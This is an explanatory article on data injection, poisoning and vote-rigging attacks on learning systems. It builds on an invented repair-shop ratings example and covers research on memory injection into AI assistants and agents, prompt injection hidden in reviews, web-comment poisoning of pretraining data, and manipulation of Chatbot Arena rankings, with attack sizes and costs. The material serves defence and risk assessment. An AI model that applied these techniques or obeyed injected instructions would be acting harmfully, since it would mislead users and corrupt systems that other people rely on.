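# Data injection attacks on AI systems that learn from user-submitted records, and how to protect data integrity

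## How user-submitted records shape what a system learns

Many AI systems learn from records that outsiders supply. A shopping site ranks products by its customers' ratings. A traffic app estimates delays from the positions phones report, and chatbot developers adjust their models using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks people leave under answers. A record is one unit of submitted data, such as a rating, vote, label, location report or survey answer. A contributor is the person, account or device that submits it. Most contributors may well be honest, but anyone who can submit a record can also submit a false one, and enough false records will change what the system learns.

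Data injection means submitting false or selected records so that a system learns something that benefits the submitter. Selected records can bias the data even when they are all true, as when a firm asks only its most satisfied customers to leave ratings.

The usual computer security tools are poorly suited to this problem because they are designed to keep outsiders out. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts firewalls, passwords and encryption with the approach of dataset builders, who "often invite the outside world in". A ratings site could keep out false ratings by refusing all customer ratings, but it would then have no data to learn from.

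### One rating, from the customer to the score and back

The running example is an invented platform that scores 200 repair shops from 20,000 customer ratings, 100 per shop, each between one and five stars. A shop's score is the mean of its ratings, and customers see the shops listed from highest score to lowest. One shop has 10 ones, 10 twos, 20 threes, 30 fours and 30 fives, for a mean of 3.6. Its rivals average 4.2, so the shop sits low in the list and its owner has a reason to want a higher score.

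Each of the shop's 30 four-star ratings begins when a customer taps four stars. The platform's app collects the rating along with the account, the shop and the time. Software then checks whether the value is between one and five, and perhaps whether the account ever booked a repair there. If the rating passes, the platform stores it as one row in a database. At the next update, the platform averages the shop's ratings, including this one, and publishes the result.

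A more elaborate platform would train a model on the stored ratings to predict which shop a particular customer would like. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the stored ratings as closely as possible. Either method combines the ratings, so nobody can tell from a score of 3.6 which hundred ratings produced it, and separating the effects of individual ratings on a trained model is even harder.

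Commercial pipelines have more steps. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) list collection, selection, pre-processing, transformation, validation, storage, training and deployment. During deployment, the operator uses the model and also gathers data for the next round of training. A fault in an early step carries forward because each step uses the output of the one before. The researchers note that training normally needs only to read the dataset, so an operator can deny the training software permission to change it. Collection can't be restricted this way because its purpose is to write new data.

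An attacker who fully controls one part of a dataset still has only partial control over the whole, and changes to the dataset affect the model only indirectly. The shop's owner can decide everything about a rating they write, but cannot change the other ratings or the formula.

After deployment, customers choose from the system's list, visit the shops near the top and rate them, and those ratings feed the next update. The published score may also influence the ratings people give. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, cite an experiment in which Cosley and colleagues gave people manipulated predictions of how much they would like an item. People tended to give ratings closer to the predictions they saw, whether or not those were accurate. It is unknown whether their opinions changed or only the ratings they reported. Lam and Riedl concluded that false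 ratings could be "doubly dangerous", since honest users whose ratings move towards a manipulated score go on to influence others.

If that is right, deleting the false ratings later will not undo all of their effect, because some of it will already be in honest people's records. The loop can also work the other way. Customers who chose a poor shop because of its inflated score may be annoyed and rate it down. Which effect is stronger will depend on how easily customers can judge the work themselves. For example, a driver can judge a late repair more easily than a badly fitted brake.

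### Adding records and other kinds of attack

Several attacks on learning systems resemble data injection but need different defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) defines data injection as an attack by someone who can add new training data but has no access to the existing training data or the learning algorithm. A shop owner does this by posting five-star ratings from invented customers. In data modification, the attacker can change the training data before the model learns from it, for example by turning the shop's one-star ratings into fives in the platform's database. That requires a break-in or an insider, such as an employee of the platform.

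Researchers use the broader term data poisoning for any corruption of a model's training data, whether by injection, alteration or deletion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to attackers who control part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Injection is the usual method. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an attacker who has not breached the defender's database can normally only add data and wait for the model to be retrained.

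Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this position "contribute", meaning that the attacker can write data but not read it, and consider it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". The attacker usually knows something about the data, though. Lam and Riedl assumed an attacker who could not see individual users' ratings but could find broad statistics and other public information, and the repair-shop platform publishes every shop's score.

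Data integrity means that records are true to their source and have been changed only by authorised, recorded steps. A database can meet this standard and still hold false ratings. If the owner submits a false rating of five and the platform stores a five, nobody has tampered with the record. Access controls on the database stop the dishonest employee from altering ratings, but they don't stop the owner from adding false ones.

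In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The wigs did not change the model, whereas a false rating works only once the system has learned from it.

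Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in that material. For example, a repair-shop review might contain a line telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend the shop. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes prompt injection as transient, because it acts while a finished model is in use, and data poisoning as persistent, because it acts during learning and stays in the model. The same text can do both, since a chatbot may obey the review today and a developer may add it to the training data for next year's model. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would catch this review but miss a false one that only praises the shop.

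### Favouring one shop or spoiling the whole list

Injectors also have different goals. Lam and Riedl distinguish attacks that "push" an item, to make the system recommend it to more people, from attacks that "nuke" an item, so fewer people see it. Both kinds of attack have a beneficiary, which is the product, person, firm or claim that gains if others believe the records. The shop with the 3.6 could benefit from high ratings for itself or from low ratings for the garage across the road.

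Other attackers want to degrade the whole system until people stop trusting it. Someone may profit from that too, and Lam and Riedl mention competing recommender systems, but it is harder to tell from the records who benefits than when one shop receives a run of fives.

Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish availability poisoning, which worsens a model's results overall, from targeted poisoning, which changes its predictions in a few chosen cases. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of performance, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". On the repair-shop platform, for example, customers would complain within days if all 200 scores became nonsense, but a single shop that climbed the list through poisoning would look just like one that had hired a better mechanic.

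For either purpose, an attacker often needs only the permissions that every user has. Lam and Riedl excluded password cracking, system hacking and bribery from their study, and their attacker could only add new users and those users' ratings. An attacker who opens many accounts is using an ordinary permission many times, and each submission on its own still looks like normal use.

### From spam filters to systems that retrain on their users

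Spam filters were researchers' first test cases because they learned from mail, and anyone could send mail. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines those counts into a score for each new message. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the learning filter of POPFile, the email project he worked on, and he describes both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). One attack added random words to a short spam message, but only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

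In the second attack, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that showed the sender whether the message had arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through, and after sending 10,000 spams to a single user he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter. He judged the method workable but impractical, and switching off remote images defeats it. In today's terms, the attack is closer to evasion than to data injection, because its aim was to find words the victim's filter already tolerated, not to change the filter.

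Other tests from that year did corrupt what a filter learned. Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam messages they used to train and test a filter. Those words then began to count against legitimate mail. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried his own injection attack on a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. He fed it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, so that thousands of useless words would dilute the evidence attached to the real ones. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 genuine spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2006, though it rested on spam filters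 alone.

Formal study developed alongside these trials. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces it to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 on evading spam filters, and credits Barreno and colleagues with dividing attacks into those at training time and those at test time in 2006. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006 as well, against software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. The Dalhousie tests are older, so the date of the first attack depends on what counts as an attack.

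Later researchers described poisoning as one mathematical problem nested inside another. In the inner problem, the defender finds the model that best fits the honest and false records together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the false records that will make this best-fitting model do what the attacker wants. Goldblum and colleagues treat most poisoning methods as exact or approximate solutions to this nested problem. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) studied defenses for systems that learn from user-provided data, and calculated approximate upper limits on the damage that a broad family of attacks could do after the defender had removed outliers.

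Meanwhile the systems that learn from their users multiplied. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training process. That holds for a model that learns once from a closed dataset. The incidents they document are of a different sort:

- In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from conversations as they happened, and took it down after users had corrupted it in less than 24 hours.
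- At about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in order to mislead its spam filter.
- Contributors to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, submitted many near-copies of one ransomware program, and the service came to misclassify that family.

All of these systems kept updating on newly received data, so the public already held a share of the control that an attacker needs.

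User-submitted text also gives attackers a way into the training data of language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines this route through comments on public web pages, and finds that pages with open submission forms and no login make up a significant fraction of the web that automated collectors can reach. Goldblum and colleagues would call this passive manipulation, in which the attacker posts data publicly and waits for someone to collect it. In active manipulation, the attacker sends records directly to the learning system.

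Systems can also learn from feedback that users actively give. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a software travel agent that learns from feedback which flight providers people prefer. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could coax a chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up, gradually shifting the model without entering the developer's internal systems.

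## Listing who can write to the data and what they gain

A write path is any way to add to or change the data a system learns from. Examples include the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer and a database administrator's login. Anyone protecting a system needs a complete list of write paths, because strictly limiting one achieves little while another stays open.

It is safer to start from the stored data and work backwards, because starting from the screens that users see makes it easy to miss paths to the data. For each table or file the training software reads, the analyst lists every account and program with permission to write to it, then traces each program's input back to a person or an outside organisation. The analyst then records what each person or organisation can add, change or delete, what they know about the system, what they would gain from false records, and what they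 would lose if caught.

A way to delete records is also a write path, even if nobody can add records through it, but it is easy to forget. The shop with the 3.6 average has ten one-star ratings among its hundred. If its owner got all ten removed, perhaps through a form for reporting abusive reviews, the average would rise to 3.89 without a single false rating.

### The list for the repair-shop platform

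Suppose the platform also has buttons for judging its suggestions, pays people to label suspicious reviews, takes ratings from a booking company and collects comments from motoring forums.

| Write path | What the actor can do | What they know | What they gain | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration: owners, rivals, customers | Add ratings; edit or delete their own | Published scores and rating counts | A better place in the list, or a worse one for a rival | A closed account, or removal from the list if the platform can identify the shop |
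| Feedback buttons: any user | Mark a suggestion as useful or useless | The suggestions they receive | More suggestions of a favoured shop | Almost nothing |
| Paid contributors | Label reviews as genuine or fake | The labelling instructions | Pay for careless work, or a bribe from a shop | Lost pay and future work |
| Partner feed: the booking company | Add, correct or withdraw thousands of ratings at once | The data format, and which records the platform rejects | Higher scores for shops that pay it commission | The contract, and possibly a lawsuit |
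| Scraped public pages: anyone who posts on the forums | Add comments; edit or delete their own before collection | Little beyond a guess at which sites the platform reads | Favourable mentions that several AI systems may collect | A forum ban |
| Staff with database access | Add, change or delete any record | Nearly everything, including the checks | A bribe, or revenge on the employer | Dismissal and prosecution |
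| A shop's "Rate us" link, which opens the platform's app with five stars filled in | Add ratings from real customers' accounts | The link format and the shop's own customers | High ratings from accounts with real bookings | Little, since the owner can call it a convenience |

An employee could do the most damage but also has the most to lose. A forum poster has far less control, but risks only a free account and can soon try again. The booking company falls between the two. Unlike the other outsiders, it can work out what the checks look for if the platform returns an error for every rejected rating. Staff permissions and fraud by paid labellers need separate controls.

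Companies post on forums to influence AI systems, even though they cannot choose which pages an AI developer collects. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had been spamming a biohacking forum on Reddit for this purpose.

### Links that wrote to other people's AI assistants

The "Rate us" link is probably the path most often left out of real lists, because the record comes from an innocent customer's account. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using a similar path to plant favourable entries in the memories of AI assistants.

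An assistant's memory is a set of saved facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. Many assistants also accept links that open them with a request already typed in. The companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and sometimes in emails. The request was for a summary of the page, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, it saved the entry alongside preferences the user had actually stated. The user might never look at the saved memories.

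Microsoft researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", meaning search-engine optimisation aimed at language models.

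This is good evidence that companies tried to influence assistants, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft used a fictional website to show how an entry reaches an assistant's saved memories. It did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many entries the assistants saved, or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who picks the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred when tested. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, goes beyond this evidence. It gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently a count of prompts, and describes the harm as having already happened.

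Checking accounts would not have stopped these links, because the accounts were genuine but someone else had composed the records. The repair-shop app could ignore any rating contained in a link and make the customer choose the stars. An assistant could ask the user before saving anything that came from a link. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, and security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

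If many users share one memory, an attacker doesn't need anyone to click on anything. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with an attack called MINJA. They targeted AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. These agents save past requests along with their own reasoning, then use the most similar ones as examples when a new request arrives.

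The attacker could only send requests and read the replies. These requests led the agent to write down a false connection, for instance that one patient's data was now filed under another patient's number. The agent saved this mistaken reasoning, which could then mislead it when someone else asked about the first patient. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a false record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for an online shopping agent.

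The results depend on users sharing one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or find another way to write to the victim's memory. The main tests also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and started with empty or nearly empty memories. When the researchers raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the hospital records but barely changed for online shopping. A large stock of honest records may therefore help, but not reliably. Any log of conversations that an agent reuses as examples belongs on the list, with every user as a possible writer.

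### Sabotage and protest

Some people who submit false records want AI systems to work badly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described one such project, Poison Fountain, shortly after its launch in January 2026. The project generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and its organisers ask website owners to hide links to this material where AI companies' web crawlers will find it. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore thought it was unclear how many sites would join, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

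Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the filtering in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 samples from the service and checked 322 by hand. Of the code samples, 66.5% had defects such as broken logic or misused functions. Even so, 93.6% of the code passed the public filters used for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed but cannot detect whether it does what it should. Results for samples of ordinary text varied much more, with one set of filters keeping 50.8% and another only 0.1%.

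Poison Fountain's measured reach is tiny. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models, stored only 14 Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own feed. StarCoder2 was trained on software repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the project's faulty code to a repository, a step that a separate tool already automates. Commercial data collectors don't publish what they gather, so the true reach could be greater. Zhang and colleagues measured what gets collected and what survives filtering, but not the effect on a model trained on it, so I would not infer damage from these figures.

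Controlled experiments give better evidence that public posts can change a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* followed planted comments through each stage of data collection. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of sampled pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of all pages. The researchers then trained small models on text containing a small amount of comments favouring one of two rival companies, and the models came to favour that company. Later training to follow instructions weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one roughly eleven times larger kept under 15%. The result may not apply to Poison Fountain, because its errors differ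 each time, while these comments all promoted the same preference.

A Reddit group has had more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison and says it has 46,000 followers, though the Reddit spokesperson it quotes uses the name r/poisonai. Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after a bite from the vice president. The search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated the claim as fact in its AI-generated answers.

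DuckDuckGo's AI search probably found the posts about the supposed death while answering, rather than learning of it in training. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which left very little time to collect the posts, train a model and release it. The search also relies on other companies' models and summarises several web sources. The answer later appeared to have been corrected, which is much easier to do for a search result than for a trained model. An operator's list should therefore include pages that a system reads while answering, as well as those it trains on.

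### Disagreement over what counts as an attack

Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts "clearly satire". Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such groups do much the same thing as companies trying to get their brands into AI answers: "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

Others defend poisoning as protest. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The salt is the closer comparison because Parks acted in full view, while a poisoned page works only if it passes for an ordinary one. The harm may also fall on a bystander, such as someone who asks a search engine a question and gets a false answer.

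An operator doesn't have to settle this argument to draw up the list, since a false record has the same effect on an average whatever its author's motive. Motive matters more when the operator chooses a response. Closing accounts may deter a shop owner who wants more customers, but protesters who object to the collection of their work may stop only if the collection ends.

### Users who coordinate their data

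Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group of users must be to steer a platform's model by coordinating changes to their own records. They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the users are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's.

In their model, a fraction α of contributors join the group, and the firm trains on the mixture

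P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ describes the ordinary records and P* the group's altered ones. Members add a signal to their records, such as unusual formatting, and attach the label they want the model to learn. Success is the probability that the trained model gives this label to a record carrying the signal. If the firm finds the best possible classifier for the mixture, then

success ≥ 1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

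Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal. Δ measures how far the desired label trails the most likely label among those records, and is at most 1.

If one ordinary record in a thousand carries the signal, a group supplying 1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 90%, even in the worst case of Δ = 1. If one in a hundred carries it, the guarantee falls to 1%. The group competes only with other records that carry its signal, so a small group can succeed if its signal is rare. The guarantee weakens when the firm's classifier is suboptimal, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in a 2024 revision.

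Researchers tested whether a group could control a language model that predicted people's skills, using nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. The group inserted a rare dash every 20 words and changed the skill label. With less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés, it gained consistent control over the predictions for résumés containing the dash. Changing labels may be impossible on a real platform, so the researchers also tried changing only the text of résumés that already had the desired label. Changing about 10% of those résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, got the skill onto the model's list of predictions but did not reliably make it the top one.

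Getting people to join may be harder than steering the model. If joining costs c, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success rate exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the group must already succeed more than 40% of the time before another self-interested person would join. Groups may also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups, whose results depend on their sizes and on how far their aims agree.

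The platform can also respond, whereas the firm in the basic model trains on whatever data it receives. In the résumé experiment, removing unusual symbols before training would have erased the signal. A platform can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under that condition.

A platform could also object that some of these records are false. A web developer's résumé labeled "database administrator" misleads an employer who relies on it, even if the group's cause is fair. Coordinated records can also be true, though. If drivers agree to give low ratings to shops that refused them a written quote, each rating reports a real experience. Deleting those ratings would make the data less accurate, and the platform might do better to publish a separate score for quotes. If the same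 drivers rate shops they have never visited, the platform has good reason to remove those ratings.

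## Estimating how many false records change the result

The shop with the 3.6 average needs 75 false five-star ratings to match its rivals' 4.2. Its 100 honest ratings add up to 360 stars. The 75 false ratings add 375, for a total of 735 stars over 175 ratings, a mean of exactly 4.2.

Those 75 ratings make up 43% of the shop's ratings, which alone determine its score. They are less than 0.4% of all ratings on the platform, so an operator who looked only at the overall share of false records would see little cause for concern. The relevant figure is the share of false records among those that affect the attacker's target.

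When a score is a plain mean, the operator can calculate the number directly. If a shop has n honest ratings with mean m, then the number of false ratings of value v that moves its score to t is

k = n(t − m)/(v − t)

For this shop, that is 100 × 0.6/0.8 = 75 false ratings. A new shop with ten ratings and the same mean would need only eight, and a shop with 1,000 ratings would need 750. The number needed also rises steeply near the top of the scale, because a five adds little to a mean already close to five. Reaching 4.5 would take 180 false ratings, and reaching 4.8 would take 600.

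Lowering a rival's score takes fewer false ratings than raising one's own, because a one-star rating is 2.6 stars below the target of 3.6, while a five-star rating is only 0.8 above the target of 4.2. Pulling a rival with 100 ratings from 4.2 to below 3.6 takes 24 one-star ratings. But each such attack affects only one rival, so an owner with more than three to overtake would do better to raise their own score.

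The effect fades if honest customers keep rating the shop as before. After another 100 honest ratings averaging 3.6, the inflated score would fall from 4.2 to 3.98. To hold it at 4.2, the owner would have to add three false ratings for every four honest ones, and each one gives the platform another chance to notice.

### Why a median or trimmed mean doesn't help

Statisticians often replace the mean with a robust average, which a few extreme values cannot move far. If a software fault stored a rating of 500, it would badly distort a shop's mean but barely affect its median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. False fives are different because they are ordinary values, like the 30 honest fives the shop already has.

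The shop's median is 4. It stays there through the first 39 false ratings, then reaches 4.5 with the 40th and 5 with the 41st. The owner gains a whole star with little more than half the false ratings that the mean would require. The median would also rank shops poorly, since most would tie at 4 or 5.

A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the ratings and averages the rest. It is 3.75 for the honest ratings and rises to about 4.44 when 75 false fives are added. This gain of 0.69 is slightly larger than the plain mean's gain of 0.6, because adding ratings increases the number cut from each end. The cut removes 17 of the 105 fives but also 17 low ratings, all of them honest.

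### How votes rank chatbots

Few learning systems are as simple as a mean. One more complex example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. Researchers have measured attacks on it using its real voting records. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models without knowing which they are, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

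The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that it still does. Each model i has a score Qᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

where s sets the scale. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. On the scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. The site looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

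An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. Asking "Who are you?" exposed the family of every model they tested more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes if an answer named its model. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 50 answers from each model to each of many prompts. With well-chosen prompts, such as mathematics problems or questions in Chinese, it identified the target with over 95% accuracy for most models.

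The researchers next simulated the attack offline on 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker voted for the target whenever a classifier with a 5% error rate detected it, and otherwise abstained. The researchers counted false votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submitted while waiting for the target to appear.

| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Interactions | Votes the model already had |
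|---|---|---|---|
| 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 | 14,514 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 | 77,509 |
| 5th up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 47,703 |
| 5th up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 47,703 |
| 129th (last) up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 2,443 |

Huang and colleagues summarise these results by saying that it takes fewer than 1,000 votes to move a leading model by one place. That is true of six of the eight one-place moves they simulated among the top five. The other two were between third and fourth place, where lifting the fourth model took 1,236 votes and lowering the third took 3,125. The gap in scores was probably wider there, and the third model had four times as many votes as the fourth, which made its score harder to change.

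As with the repair shops, the size of the whole dataset matters little. The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first were under 0.2% of all votes but equal to 6.6% of that model's own votes. This is far below the 43% that the repair shop needed, because the leading models' scores were close together and fewer false votes could change their order.

A leaderboard does not necessarily become safer as it grows, because the number of votes per model can fall. By May 2025 the site, by then renamed LMArena, had over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). That is roughly 15,000 votes per model, counting each vote for both models, compared with about 26,000 in Huang and colleagues' dataset.

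Each battle pairs two of the 129 models at random, so a given model appears in about one battle in 65. An attacker who needs 3,127 useful votes must therefore submit roughly 200,000 prompts. Those extra prompts give the site far more suspicious activity to detect than the votes alone would.

### Using the battles that don't include the target

An attacker can avoid most of this waste. In the repair-shop example, rating one shop leaves every other shop's mean unchanged, but Bradley-Terry scores are all connected, so a vote between two models can shift the position of a third. If the target ranks just below model B, a vote for model C over model B lowers B's score and helps the target pass it.

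Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that uses this property in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Their classifier identifies both models in each battle. The attacker then works out which of four options (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) would most improve the target model's score relative to the model one place above it. This calculation uses past votes, but an approximate version needs only the public leaderboard scores.

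In an idealised simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised a target by about ten places on average. Over the same number of battles, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared raised it by four places. The first method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared, so showing a suspect model less often would not stop it.

Min and colleagues say that "hundreds" of new votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. This is a much stronger claim than the similar-sounding result of Huang and colleagues, because Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote. Counted that way, the older attack needs about 10,000 votes or more to climb one place. Most of Min and colleagues' detailed tests used far more than hundreds of votes, so that figure is best read as the number needed for a small move under favourable conditions.

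A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that sometimes made mistakes. The attacker gained an average of five places with access to past votes and three with public scores alone. Honest votes arriving at the same time made little difference. In the idealised setting, adding 100,000 of them reduced the gain by about one place.

### What an attack costs

The number of false records becomes more informative once the operator puts a price on it. Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

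cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_fixed

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number one account can perform before the site blocks it. The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the price of one action, and c_fixed is the cost of preparation, which on Chatbot Arena means training the classifier.

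On a site with no defences, an attacker can do everything from one account and each action costs almost nothing, so preparation is the only significant expense. Huang and colleagues put this at no more than $440. They used 200 prompts, and collecting 50 answers to each prompt from each of 30 models costs about $2.20 per prompt. The figure is for a hypothetical site, as Chatbot Arena has always had some protection.

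An operator can use the formula to compare defences. For example, if an attacker needs the 206,000 interactions that lifted a model from fifth to first, and we assume invented prices of $1 per account and one cent per action, a limit of 100 actions per account means the attacker needs 2,060 accounts and pays $4,560 in total. A limit of ten raises this to 20,600 accounts and $23,100. Users in the dataset cast 3.5 votes each on average, so a limit of ten would probably inconvenience only a minority.

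Huang and colleagues also suggest ignoring any prompt that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every action, at $2.20 each, which would cost about $453,000 for the same climb. This estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier still worked on prompts it had never seen. On answers from the real site, it correctly recognised each of three models in at least 22 of 30 cases. A model's owner could recognise its answers even more easily by keeping a log of them and checking whether a new answer is in it.

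For the repair shop, N is 75 and the attack needs no preparation. If the platform accepts one rating per account, the owner needs 75 accounts, and buying them is almost the whole cost. The operator can compare that cost with the value of a higher place in the list. At $10 each, the accounts would cost $750, which a shop that earns $100 on each extra repair would recover in eight repairs, so that price would not deter the owner for long.

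### Chatbot Arena's defences, then and now

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked on defences with its developers, three of whom helped write the paper. The site already had bot protection, limits on users' activity and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

Another defence compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. In tests, it caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. The site could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

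The defenses Min and colleagues tested also had mixed results. Suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Comparing votes with the usual pattern worked against their own attack until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal, which reduced detection accuracy to 20% and the attacker's gain by less than 15%. When they discarded votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, the target still rose six or seven places. That filter would also discard honest votes from people who saw a weak model give an unusually good answer.

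The site's developers, who had access to the logs, stated in the 2025 paper that they were "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This is some evidence that no such attempts had occurred, but the most careful attacks in these simulations were also the hardest to detect.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which protections remain. The site is now called Arena, and neither its April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nor the newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes any bot checks, login requirements or voting limits. These may well exist, since companies often keep such details private. TTS Arena, a smaller leaderboard for speech models, publishes more about its rules. Its *Voting* requires voters to sign in with an account at least 30 days old.

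Arena does describe measures that make its results easier to check. It publishes its ranking code and part of its data, waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and records every change of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which had entries as recent as October 2026. The 1,000-vote minimum is low compared with these simulations, in which the last-placed model had 2,443 votes and needed only 126 false ones to move up one place.

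Arena now also shows a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in the scores. This makes a climb of one place less impressive to a careful reader. But the spread only accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, not for whether those votes are honest.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

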